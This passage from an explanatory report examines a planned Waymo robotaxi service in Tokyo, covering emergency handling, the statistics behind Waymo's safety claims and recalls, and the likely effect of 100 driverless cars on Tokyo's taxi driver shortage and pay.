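A strong earthquake could combine the problems of both San Francisco incidents. Traffic lights could fail while crowds walk home because the trains have stopped. Cracked roads and fallen walls would make the cars' maps unreliable. Mobile networks might slow down or fail just as requests for help rose. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that networks slowed down or failed in the San Francisco power cut.

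After a very strong earthquake, Tokyo's police would stop cars from entering the area inside the ring road Kannana-dōri, which includes most of the seven trial wards. They would also reserve some main roads for emergency vehicles. The robotaxis would have to get out of the way without waiting for individual instructions. An earthquake warning could prompt them to slow down and pull over, but they would also need to avoid bridges, level crossings and the reserved roads.

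Drivers in Japan who abandon their car after an earthquake are supposed to leave the key inside and the doors unlocked so that others can move it. In Austin, the officer moved the driverless car while in contact with Waymo, which might be impossible in Tokyo if phone networks were down. Police and firefighters would need a secure way to unlock a driverless taxi and switch it to manual driving without a connection.

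The companies would also need enough people to collect stranded cars. If ten crews each took half an hour per car, moving a fleet of 100 would take five hours, and blocked roads could make the job much longer. A fleet that size would obstruct far fewer streets than Waymo's San Francisco fleet, but one car stopped in the wrong place can still delay an ambulance.

A typhoon is easier to prepare for because forecasters can usually predict it days ahead. The partners could stop service early, bring the cars back before roads flood and charge them in case the power fails. This would leave passengers with fewer taxis just as the railways were suspending trains, but a car stranded in a flooded underpass would be worse.

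A network failure could stop the service on an otherwise normal day. In July 2022, a fault at the Japanese mobile operator KDDI disrupted calls and data for more than two days. Giving each car access to at least two independent networks would reduce this risk if the monitoring centre also had backup connections. Supervisors would also need another way to reach local crews, such as radio, because a car that has stopped safely may still need someone to move it.

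## How safe are Waymo's cars, and would the record carry over to Tokyo?

Waymo's driverless cars have had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same parts of five American metropolitan areas. Researchers outside the company found a smaller but still large difference over an earlier period. None of this evidence comes from Japan, and 100 cars would probably have to drive in Tokyo for years before their own record could show fewer serious injuries.

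### What "15 times safer" means

When the Tokyo service was announced in September 2026, Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana described the cars as "over 15 times safer than human drivers". On 30 October, when Toyota and Waymo announced their next steps, the other co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, called them "up to 20x safer" in terms of serious crash injuries in the areas where Waymo operates.

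A driver who is 15 times safer than average has one crash over a distance in which the average driver has 15, or about 93% fewer. Twenty times safer means 95% fewer, so the two claims differ by only about two percentage points.

Mawakana didn't specify the kind of crash, the place or the period. The most likely basis is an update that Waymo (2026) published in June, which reported 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. It covered more than 220 million driverless miles through March in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. Dolgov's figure matches the next update, which Waymo posted on 24 September and which extends the count through June. The reduction was 82% for crashes that caused any injury, so by that measure the cars were between five and six times safer.

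Waymo made a vaguer claim at a briefing in Tokyo in March. In the English account, Waymo (2026) quotes its chief product officer on "a 93% improvement in safety performance". The figure is 92% in the Japanese version, and Waymo doesn't specify the kind of crash in either.

The large multiples also rest on very few crashes. Waymo's percentages imply that its cars had three crashes with serious or fatal injuries by June 2026, when average human drivers would have had about 58. One more crash would have reduced "20 times" to less than 15, and one fewer would have raised it to 29. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere between about 85% and 99%. Even 85% would be a big improvement, but three crashes are too few to establish an exact multiple.

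### How Waymo makes the comparison

According to its safety page, Waymo divides its crashes by the miles its cars have driven without a human driver, then calculates the same rate for human drivers.

The crash data come from reports that American law requires companies to send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Waymo must report every crash in which an airbag inflates or anyone alleges an injury. It counts these crashes regardless of who was at fault.

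The human benchmark comes from police crash records and official traffic estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. Waymo then makes three choices that affect the result:

- It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. These tend to be dense areas where human drivers crash more often, so this usually raises the benchmark.
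- It corrects for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, about 32% of the total according to a national estimate. If police record 68 crashes out of every 100, dividing by 0.68 raises the human rate by 47%.
- It counts vehicles in crashes instead of crashes. If two cars each travel 100 miles and then collide, each driver has had one crash in 100 miles, even though there was only one crash in 200 miles of traffic.

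The last choice is needed for a fair comparison, because Waymo's miles cover only one of the vehicles in a typical collision. The correction for unreported crashes is less certain, since reporting habits differ between cities. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not correct the figures for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

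Waymo also publishes 95% confidence intervals, which show how far chance could have shifted a result. They don't account for errors in the benchmark, such as a wrong estimate of unreported crashes.

### The record up to June 2026

Waymo's latest figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles, about 437 million km. The counts in the first three rows of the table are calculated from Waymo's published percentages.

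| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected of human drivers | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Pedestrian crash with injury | 7 | 93 | 0.03 | 0.34 | −93% |
| Cyclist crash with injury | 9 | 65 | 0.03 | 0.24 | −86% |
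| Motorcycle crash with injury | 8 | 43 | 0.03 | 0.16 | −82% |

The biggest gain was at junctions, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury-causing collisions with other vehicles and human drivers would have had 404. The smallest was in rear-end collisions, which made up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo's cars had 88 of these, and human drivers would have had 169. A careful driver can avoid hitting the car in front but has less control over whether the car behind hits them.

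The reduction in injury crashes also varied by city, from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. Most of that variation comes from the human drivers, whose benchmark rate ranged from 1.95 crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's rate stayed between 0.52 and 0.86 in every city. A city with safer human drivers would show a smaller reduction even if Waymo's cars drove just as well there.

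The method has passed peer review. Kusano and colleagues (2025), mostly Waymo employees, used it to compare 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving and found 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. They sorted crashes into eleven types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of crash types, notes that junction collisions showed the largest reduction in that study.

The reported reduction in serious injuries has grown with almost every update since. It was 91% at nearly 100 million miles, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows*, and 92% at about 170 million miles in Waymo's March 2026 update. These totals overlap, so the updates don't independently confirm each other. But the percentages suggest that Waymo added about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026 without recording another serious crash, while human drivers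 would have had around 20 over the same distance.

The serious-injury total is uncertain because Waymo counts an injury as serious only if a police report classes it that way, and marks the case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. With a total of only three, one or two missing reports would change the result noticeably.

### An independent comparison

The best outside check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. The researchers judged which robotaxi crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police, instead of estimating how many crashes human drivers fail to report.

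The researchers started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024, covering several companies. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded events off public roads, trips under manual control and things that were not really crashes, such as a parking barrier touching a car, which left 736. They judged 159 of these serious enough that a reasonable person would at least possibly have called the police. Of those 159, 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver.

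The crash rates follow directly from the counts:

- Waymo: 64 crashes ÷ 49.957 million miles = 1.28 per million miles
- Human drivers: 901,525 crash involvements ÷ 221,992 million miles = 4.06 per million miles

Waymo's rate of 1.28 was 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. The human miles come largely from Los Angeles and Phoenix, while Waymo drove mostly in Phoenix and San Francisco. Weighting the human rates by where Waymo drove changes the result only slightly, to 67%.

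For crashes with injuries, the reduction was 81%, close to Waymo's own 82%. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because the two methods differ greatly in some cities. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Their figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland and quieter suburbs, and doesn't add unreported crashes. Waymo's estimate is probably closer to the streets its cars use, but the fivefold difference shows how much the results depend on the benchmark. A deliberately harsh test compares Waymo's fullest count for all its cities, 0.67, with the IIHS human rate of 1.49. Waymo's rate is still 55% lower.

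The study also found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did. They were hit from behind 40% less often, though this second difference could be due to chance. The researchers thought the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor to ten of the 64 crashes.

### What the record shows about deaths

Fatal crashes are so rare that even 271 million miles are too few for a firm conclusion. In the IIHS data, human drivers had 4,895 fatal crash involvements in 222 billion miles, or one every 45 million miles. Waymo had none in its 50 million miles up to the end of 2024. Average human drivers would have had about one over that distance, with a one-in-three chance of having none.

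Human drivers at that rate would have had about six over the full 271 million miles. Waymo includes deaths in its "serious injury or worse" figure but doesn't publish a separate rate for them, because its cars haven't yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

At least two people died in 2025 in crashes that involved driverless Waymo cars. In San Francisco, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. In Tempe, near Phoenix, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and was then hit by another car. Even if those were the only deaths, two instead of six could be luck. The low rate of serious injuries is a better reason to expect fewer deaths, since factors such as speed and late braking tend to cause both.

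Simulation offers some further support. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. But Waymo built the simulations, and they can't test for faults in the car that nobody thought to include.

### Objections to the comparison

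Waymo employees did most of this research, and the company has an interest in the result. Hawkins (2026) reported that some safety advocates call the data incomplete. Waymo responds that anyone can download its crash list and mileage and repeat the calculation. The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin got the 91% figure from his own analysis in 2025, which checked the arithmetic but not the underlying data. Even the IIHS study relies on Waymo for the mileage, since companies don't have to report it. A false mileage total seems unlikely, because it would be a serious fraud that many employees could expose, but a legal duty to report mileage would remove the doubt.

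A more important objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, because the benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues point out that beating the benchmark doesn't by itself make a car "safe", since it measures how people drive, not how well they could. Waymo replies that the average is the right comparison for estimating how its cars change road safety today. That is reasonable for American cities, where a robotaxi may replace a trip in any kind of car. In Tokyo, however, the cars would mostly replace professional taxi drivers, and Japan's approval process applies the standard of a competent and careful human. Waymo says there are no public data good enough to compare its cars with taxi drivers.

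Critics also suspect that the cars have easier routes. Quartz (2026) cites analysts who note that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The same article says the human drivers travel identical routes, but the benchmark matches districts, not individual streets. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study were on roads with limits of 25 mph (40 km/h) or less, compared with 8% of the human ones, so Waymo probably drove more on slow streets. But 41% of its crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers, which suggests that its cars do more night driving, which is riskier. Neither comparison corrects for speed limits or time of day, so part of the difference could come from the roads.

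Insurance claims suggest that Waymo's safety record owes little to its cars being newer than most. Researchers from Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re compared claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that, in this comparison, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars. For property damage claims, the reductions were 88% and 86%.

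Empty cars make the injury figures look better too, because nobody inside can get hurt. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty car. Of those, 19% caused an injury or possible injury, compared with 45% of the crashes with passengers aboard. If all 64 crashes had caused injuries as often as those with passengers, Waymo's injury rate would still have been about two thirds below human drivers'. Waymo adds that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board, and its airbag figures show a similar reduction.

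The hardest objection to answer is that Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes its cars cause without touching anyone, for example by braking suddenly so that two other vehicles collide. Waymo argues that police records don't count an untouched vehicle either, so the same rule applies to both sides. That is fair only if robotaxis and human drivers cause such crashes equally often, which nobody has shown. Robotaxis could cause more of them by stopping unexpectedly in traffic. Waymo does count a crash if another car hits the stopped robotaxi.

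### School buses, a child and construction zones

Crash rates can also leave out dangerous driving that happens not to hurt anyone. American drivers must usually stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop sign out, because children may be crossing. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. By late November, the school district in Austin had counted Waymo cars illegally passing school buses 19 times.

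Waymo updated its software that month and filed a recall in December covering more than 3,000 cars. A robotaxi recall is usually a software update, which the company can install without customers bringing in their cars. But the Austin district reported five more illegal passes after Waymo said it had fixed the problem. In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes independently of the regulator, opened its own inquiry. One cause of the illegal passes was wrong advice from a remote assistant rather than a fault in the driving software.

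On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked vehicle. According to Waymo, the car braked from 27 km/h to less than 10 km/h before it hit the child, who had minor injuries. Waymo estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 23 km/h. If that estimate is right, the impact had less than a fifth of the energy it would have had with a human driver.

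The car may still have been going too fast before the child appeared. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car drove cautiously enough near a school at drop-off time, and the NTSB opened one too. A driver who expects children to appear might have slowed to 15 km/h before any child was visible. This matters for Tokyo, where parked vans and narrow streets also hide people. The NTSB usually takes one to two years to finish an investigation, so its full findings on the child and the school buses may not be available by the time the partners want to start the service.

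Waymo filed its next recall report on 17 June 2026 because its cars could drive into freeway construction zones at speed. According to the report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars either failed to recognise the zone or gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard. Waymo had started installing new software the day before it filed, and NHTSA's record shows that every car able to run without a driver had it by 29 June.

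Waymo's safety comparison covers only ordinary streets, not freeways. If the Tokyo service uses expressways, the 95% figure won't be direct evidence of how safe the cars are there.

NHTSA closed an earlier investigation in July 2025, after Waymo had changed its software to avoid gates, chains and similar barriers. Waymo can correct every car within two weeks, which is an advantage over human drivers, who each have to learn from their own mistakes. But because the cars run the same software, one fault can affect the whole fleet until somebody notices it.

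The school bus problem probably won't recur in Tokyo, because drivers in Japan don't have to stop for a stopped school bus, only slow down and check for children. A similar failure with another local rule is more likely. Waymo had driven for years in America before its cars' behavior around school buses became a public issue.

### How Japan's crashes differ

Japan has between four and five road deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres, compared with nearly eight in the United States. But Japanese police record more injury crashes, roughly 0.4 per million vehicle-kilometres against about 0.3 in the United States. Slower traffic makes crashes less deadly, and Japanese police may also record more minor injuries. These are national averages, so they give only a rough idea of central Tokyo.

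Pedestrians and cyclists also make up a larger share of road deaths in Japan than in the United States. Japan's National Police Agency counted 2,678 road deaths in 2023, including 973 pedestrians and 346 cyclists, or 49% together. In the United States, the two groups made up 21% of 40,901 deaths. The Japanese total includes only people who died within 24 hours of a crash, while the American total covers 30 days, but that can't explain such a large gap in the shares.

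This seems to favour Waymo, because it reduces injury crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists by more than it reduces injury crashes overall. Such crashes make up about 15% of the injury crashes expected of human drivers in Waymo's American areas. If they made up half, and Waymo did as well with each type of crash as it does now, its overall reduction would rise from 82% to about 85%.

The independent evidence on pedestrians and cyclists is much weaker. In the IIHS study, driverless Waymo cars had one police-reportable crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists. The cyclist crash rate was 19% higher than for human drivers, but the confidence interval ran from 62% lower to 269% higher. That range is too wide to confirm or contradict the results from Waymo's much larger dataset. Pedestrians and cyclists also behave differently in Tokyo, so the American reduction for each type of crash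 may not hold there.

Waymo's advantage could also shrink if Tokyo's human drivers are safer. If Waymo's injury crash rate there were the same as in America, 0.67 per million miles, but the human benchmark were half as high, the reduction would fall from 82% to 64%. Nobody has published a human benchmark for the Tokyo wards where Waymo is testing. Waymo also can't simply reuse the American injury categories, because Japanese police define a serious injury as one that needs at least 30 days of treatment.

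The best evidence that Waymo's safety record can carry over to a new city comes from its newer American cities. In Austin, its cars had 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 21 million miles, and in Atlanta 87% fewer over nearly nine million. Both services opened to the public in 2025, long after those in Phoenix and San Francisco, and the cars did about as well despite a much shorter local history. But people in all four cities drive on the right, with similar rules and signs. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to places where Waymo doesn't yet operate, even within the United States.

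### How Waymo decides that a city is ready

According to its safety page, Waymo decides whether a new service is safe enough through a review before each software release. It uses its crash record only afterwards, to check whether the review worked.

The review applies Waymo's twelve acceptance criteria. The tests cover the car and its equipment, the way it drives, and the operation around it. Waymo puts the results into a safety case, which the new UN regulation also requires. A separate analysis examines whether the process was suitable.

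One of Waymo's tests uses a stricter comparison than the public crash figures. It simulates dangerous situations and compares Waymo's software with a model of a human driver who is sober, awake and already looking at the hazard. In a study of reconstructed fatal crashes, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo (2022) found that the modeled human would have prevented 62.5% of the crashes and Waymo's software 75%. Comparing the software with this model is closer to Japan's "competent and careful" standard than comparing it with all drivers. For Tokyo, the model would need realistic reaction times and habits for Japanese roads, and the simulations would need situations that occur there.

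The next stage is usually driverless rides for employees, and it can be short. In July 2026 Waymo announced that these rides would soon begin in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, and by the start of September members of the public were riding in three of those cities. A stage this short makes sense if its purpose is to find practical problems, but a small fleet can't produce meaningful injury statistics in less than two months.

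Waymo publishes the categories and methods of its review but not the results for each city, so outsiders can judge the review only by how the cars perform after a service opens. Those results are good in American cities, apart from faults that Waymo didn't catch in its review, such as those involving school buses. For Tokyo, Japan's transport ministry will at least see some of the evidence before the service starts.

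### How long 100 cars would need

If each of the 100 cars drove 200 km a day, the fleet would cover 7.3 million km a year. Average human drivers would have about one crash with a serious or fatal injury over that distance, going by Waymo's American benchmark. A full year without such a crash would therefore be very weak evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers.

If human drivers would average *m* crashes over some distance, the chance that they would have none is e^(−m). That chance drops below 2.5%, the usual limit for one side of a 95% confidence interval, when *m* reaches about 3.7. So a fleet with no crashes has to drive the distance over which human drivers would average about 3.7 crashes to show, at that confidence level, that it crashes less often than they do.

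For minor injuries, a perfect record is unrealistic. If the cars were 82% safer than human drivers, as in America, they would need to drive the distance over which humans have about 7.2 injury crashes to have an over 80% chance of showing a clear advantage. The table applies the American benchmarks to both cases.

| Outcome | Human benchmark, per million km | Distance needed | Time for 100 cars |
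|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 2.3 | 3 million km | 5 months |
| Serious injury or death | 0.13 | 28 million km | nearly 4 years |
| Death | 0.014 | 270 million km | 37 years |

Waymo's American cars drive further. In March Waymo reported over four million miles a week, or about 300 km a day for each of the roughly 3,000 cars it had then. At that rate, the times in the table would fall by about a third. But they would double if serious crashes were half as common in Tokyo as in Waymo's American areas. The service will also start with fewer than 100 cars, so the real wait will be longer than the table shows.

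Early results can be very misleading, as they were in Austin. In the IIHS data, Waymo's crash rate there in 2024 was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but that was based on only two crashes in 555,000 miles, about as far as 100 cars in Tokyo would drive in six weeks. The injury rate over the next 20 million miles was much lower.

A serious crash in the service's first year in Tokyo would be harder to dismiss. If the American record carried over fully, the chance of one would be about 5%, compared with about 60% for average human drivers covering the same distance. One such crash would therefore be a good reason to doubt that the cars were 20 times safer than human drivers in Tokyo, even if another driver was at fault, because the American figures include those crashes too. It wouldn't prove that the cars were worse than human drivers.

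## Would it ease Tokyo's driver shortage, and what would it do to drivers?

A hundred robotaxis would make little difference to Tokyo's taxi supply or its drivers. They would provide about 0.4% as many trips as the city's company taxis do now, or about as many as 180 drivers provide. Tokyo's taxi companies have recently been gaining that many drivers every month. A fleet of several thousand would matter much more, and its effect on drivers would depend on how fast it grew.

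### Driver numbers in Japan and Tokyo

Japan was losing taxi drivers long before the pandemic. Transport ministry figures show that taxi companies had 381,943 drivers in March 2005 and 261,671 in March 2020, a fall of nearly a third. They had lost another 46,700 by March 2023. *taxi today in Japan 2026* (2026), a yearbook from the national taxi federation (全タク連), puts the number at 224,428 in March 2025. By September 2025 it had recovered to about 87% of its March 2020 level.

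Central Tokyo has done better. The Tokyo taxi association publishes driver counts in *東京のタクシー2026* (2026) for the official taxi zone, which covers the 23 wards and the neighbouring cities of Musashino and Mitaka.

| Drivers | March 2020 | March 2023 | Latest | Latest as share of March 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, company drivers | 261,671 | 214,972 | 224,428 (March 2025) | 86% |
| Central Tokyo, company drivers | 70,679 | 61,069 | 66,733 (March 2026) | 94% |
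| Central Tokyo, owner-drivers | 11,517 | 9,574 | 8,584 (March 2026) | 75% |

The Tokyo figures count everyone registered to drive for a company, including people not currently doing so. In December 2025, the Tokyo Taxi Center, which keeps the register, counted 66,746 registered company drivers, but only 54,663 of them held the card a driver needs to work. The second number is a better guide to how many people drive for Tokyo's taxi companies.

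The shortage is worse outside Tokyo. In July 2024, according to Japan's transport ministry, Aomori in the far north had 76% as many taxi drivers as in March 2020 and was still losing them. Their average age was 65.5. A robotaxi service in central Tokyo would not help passengers in Aomori unless it later spread to places with fewer customers and much more snow.

Tokyo's drivers are also younger than those elsewhere in Japan. The transport ministry's *東京のタクシー運賃改定について* (2026) gives an average age of 55.6 for Tokyo and 63.3 for the country. The federation puts the national average at 56.8, but it uses a wage survey that probably leaves out many of the smallest firms. Tokyo's average has fallen from above 58 in the mid-2010s, so its workforce is not simply ageing towards retirement.

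### Pay, hours and the recovery in recruitment

Tokyo's taxi drivers earned an average of 5.02 million yen in 2024, compared with 6.44 million for all workers in the city, according to 東京ハイヤー・タクシー協会's *東京のタクシー2025* (2025), the previous edition of its yearbook. In the same survey, taxi drivers' average earnings were 3.37 million yen in 2021 and 5.86 million in 2023. Daily revenue per working taxi hardly changed between 2023 and 2024, so the apparent drop in earnings may be partly due to sampling.

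Many drivers work every other day. A typical shift has 15 hours of work and three hours of breaks, and drivers do 11 to 13 of these a month, or 165 to 195 working hours. Since April 2024, national rules have required at least 22 hours of rest after such a shift. The long days off attract some people, but many others can't work these hours.

The ministry credits the recovery in Tokyo to a fare rise of about 14% in November 2022. Most drivers earn commission, so higher fares raise their pay. But fares were probably only part of the cause, because the recovery came more than a year later. Tokyo had 61,997 company drivers when the fares rose and 61,551 in March 2024. It then gained nearly 3,000 in a year.

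Qualifying had become much easier by then. 東京ハイヤー・タクシー協会's *おかげさまで114年目 タクシーは「進化」し続けます！* (2026) lists the changes. In December 2022 the minimum age fell from 21 to 19 for people who take an extra course. In February 2024 the government abolished a geography test that about half of candidates failed. In September 2025 it cut the training for a taxi licence from 40 hours to 29, which a student can finish in three days. Companies can now also recruit drivers from abroad under a visa for skilled workers.

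Recruitment in Tokyo has therefore recovered, although not completely. The city gained another 2,209 company drivers in the year to March 2026. In December 2024 Nikkei Asia reported that the Waymo project aimed to resolve a severe shortage of taxi drivers, but in September 2026 Waymo and Nihon Kotsu both spoke of "future" shortages, which fits the Tokyo figures better.

### Idle taxis and busy mornings

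Tokyo has enough taxis but too few people to drive them. Companies in central Tokyo had about 25,200 taxis on an average day in the year to March 2026, and about 17,550 of them went out, leaving about 7,700 idle. Some taxis are always being repaired, but the share in use fell from 77.7% in the year to March 2017 to 74.3% in the year to March 2020 and 69.6% in the year to March 2026.

The taxis that do go out are not full all day. They travel more than half of their distance without a passenger, much as they did before the pandemic. The shortage comes from a mismatch at particular hours. To measure it, the ministry uses data from taxi apps to estimate how many more cars each area needs at each time of the week. The ministry's Tokyo office published these figures for the central zone:

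| Time | Missing taxis, March 2024 | Missing taxis, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monday to Friday, 7:00–10:59 | 1,780 | 870 |
| Friday and Saturday, 16:00–19:59 | 1,100 | none listed |
| Saturday, 0:00–4:59 | 2,540 | none listed |
| Sunday, 10:00–13:59 | 270 | none listed |

These estimates count missing cars, so they don't show how long passengers wait. They also leave out people who look for a taxi on the street and give up. But other evidence is consistent with them. The ministry found that in about 90% of time slots, an app request was more likely to get a car in 2025 than in 2023. In the Tokyo association's survey of passengers, the share who had ever felt that taxis were scarce fell from 58% in 2024 to 55% in 2025. The question covers any past experience, so the answers would change slowly even if the shortage had ended.

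The morning shortage is partly due to how companies arrange shifts. Many drivers traditionally leave the depot between 7:00 and 13:00 and return in the early hours, which suits late-night demand. Since January 2024 the Tokyo association has asked its members to move some shifts, for example to run from 16:00 to 10:00 the next day. The ministry has also let companies temporarily use 734 idle taxi licences, though each extra car still needs a driver.

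Japan's limited ride-sharing scheme, which began in April 2024, supplies drivers at these same hours. People with an ordinary licence can carry passengers in private cars if a taxi company employs and manages them. By late July 2025, 143 of central Tokyo's 307 taxi operators had taken part, according to 国土交通省's *日本版ライドシェア（道路運送法第78条第3号の自家用車活用事業）の実施事業者数*. The shortage estimate also determines the basic limit on how many cars the companies may use, which is now 870 on weekday mornings, or 5% of the taxis that work on an average day. The authorities can allow more in extreme heat, in heavy rain or when trains stop. The number of private cars actually in use may be much lower than the limit.

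### What 100 robotaxis would add

At Waymo's American average of about 18 trips per car per day, 100 cars would make about 1,800 trips a day. Central Tokyo's company taxis made 162.2 million trips in the year to March 2026, or 444,000 a day, so the robotaxis would add 0.4%. The real increase would be slightly smaller, since this total leaves out owner-drivers.

That average may be too low. California's official trip count and the estimated fleets in San Francisco and Los Angeles suggest that each car there makes up to 24 trips a day. At that rate, 100 cars in Tokyo would make 2,400 trips a day, or 0.5% of the current total.

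Tokyo's taxis average 17.6 trips a day when idle cars are included, almost the same as Waymo's cars. Waymo's average also includes cars that are charging, under repair or not yet in service. On a day when it works, a Tokyo taxi makes 25.3 trips. A driverless car has no driver to tire, but two or more drivers usually share a Tokyo taxi, so it already works through most of the day and night.

At 25.3 trips per taxi, 1,800 trips a day is the work of about 71 taxis. Where drivers work every other day, each taxi does one long shift a day, so the robotaxis would do the equivalent of about 71 long shifts. The Tokyo association reckons on 2.5 drivers per taxi, which makes about 180 drivers. That ratio fits the shift pattern, since a driver who works 12 days a month covers two fifths of a taxi's month. If the robotaxis were as busy as California's, they would do the work of about 240 drivers. Either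 figure is less than 0.5% of the people who currently hold a driver's card.

How many robotaxis it would take to close the gap depends on what counts as the gap.

| Gap in central Tokyo | Size | Robotaxis needed |
|---|---|---|
| Official shortage on weekday mornings | 870 taxis | about 970 |
| Fewer taxis at work per day than in the year to March 2020 | 1,840 taxis | about 2,600 |
| Fewer trips per day than in the year to March 2020 | 84,000 trips | about 4,700 |

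The first row assumes nine in ten robotaxis are available in the morning and each serves as many passengers as a taxi would. The other two rows use Waymo's average of 18 trips a day. The first row is the best measure of a shortage. Some of the missing trips in the last row are probably ones people no longer want to make by taxi, because fares have risen and more people work from home.

If 90 of its 100 cars were on the road, the planned fleet would cover about a tenth of the morning shortage of 870 taxis. That shortage is spread over the whole zone, but the robotaxis will serve only some neighbourhoods, so passengers there might notice more of a difference. The partners could also charge and clean the cars overnight and, with no shift change to work around, have almost all of them ready by 7:00.

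The official shortage lasts only 20 hours a week. A fleet large enough to end it would still be on the street, or parked at a cost, for the other 148 hours. Ride-sharing drivers go home when the morning rush ends, but a company that has paid for robotaxis has a strong incentive to keep them working. For most of the week, they would compete with taxis that already have room for more passengers.

### How robotaxis could affect drivers' pay

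The first service would cost drivers very little. If all 1,800 trips were taken from company taxis and pay fell in proportion, the average Tokyo driver would lose about 20,000 yen a year. Drivers who stayed in the neighbourhoods that the robotaxis serve would lose more. If those areas produced a fifth of all taxi trips, these drivers would lose about 2% of their pay, or 100,000 yen a year. They could avoid part of this loss by working elsewhere. Losses would also be smaller because some robotaxi passengers would otherwise have taken a train or walked.

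Passengers who book by app are the most open to switching, since nobody can hail a Waymo car on the street. In the year to March 2026, a third of central Tokyo's taxi trips were for passengers who had called or booked, and the number of these trips rose 16% from the year before. 100 robotaxis would have a share of about 1.2% of these trips. Street hails are safer from the competition for now, but they are a shrinking part of the business.

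When Tokyo's taxis lost passengers on a large scale during the pandemic, drivers' pay fell much more than their numbers. In the year to March 2021, taxi trips in central Tokyo fell by 40%. Companies kept more cars in the depot, which limited the fall in revenue per working taxi to 26%. Average pay for 2020 was 30% lower than for 2019, but the number of registered company drivers fell by only 4% that year.

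Commission explains much of this. Some Tokyo companies pay drivers entirely by commission and top up their pay if it falls below the minimum wage. At Tokyo's minimum of 1,226 yen an hour, a driver working 180 hours a month would earn about 2.6 million yen a year before extra pay for nights and overtime. That is roughly half the 2024 average, so pay could fall a long way before the company had to make up the difference. The comparison with the pandemic isn't exact, because government support helped companies keep staff then and demand later returned, while passengers lost to robotaxis might not come back.

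American cities have far more robotaxis, but their effect on drivers is difficult to separate from other changes. Most ride-hailing drivers there are independent contractors who choose their own hours. If they lose trips, they wait longer between passengers or stop driving, and no company has to announce redundancies. Waymo provides enough rides in California to be a serious competitor there, but some of its passengers would otherwise have taken a bus or driven themselves, so the ride count doesn't measure how many trips drivers lost.

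Earnings can also fall because more people sign up to drive or because Uber and Lyft change their rates. A fair test would measure how drivers' hourly income, net of fuel and other expenses, changed after robotaxis arrived, and compare that with the change in similar cities that had none. Even an accurate estimate from American cities would need adjusting for Tokyo, where most taxi drivers are employees and the authorities control fares and the number of taxis.

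### What taxi companies and unions want

Taxi company associations support robotaxis, provided that taxi companies run them. The national federation, 全タク連, wants robotaxis to be at least as safe as today's taxis and wants taxi operators to be responsible for their safety. In October 2025 its members resolved to take an active part in developing robotaxi services. The government aims to have 10,000 automated buses, taxis and trucks in service in fiscal 2030, so the companies have reason to secure a role early.

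The federation isn't neutral on this plan, because its chairman, Ichiro Kawanabe, also chairs GO. In Waymo's *New beginnings in Japan* (2025), Kawanabe said self-driving technology would help maintain transport as Japan's population aged and labour became scarce.

The federation treats the labour shortage differently when it argues against ride-sharing. It opposes a law that would let technology companies run ride-sharing services without a taxi firm, partly on the grounds that the recovery in driver numbers makes the law unnecessary. Both positions can be right if the shortage is easing now but will return as drivers retire. Both also protect taxi companies. The federation objects that ride-sharing platforms avoid legal responsibility for trips and treat drivers as self-employed. A robotaxi run by Nihon Kotsu raises neither problem, but it could take as many passengers from drivers as ride-sharing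 would.

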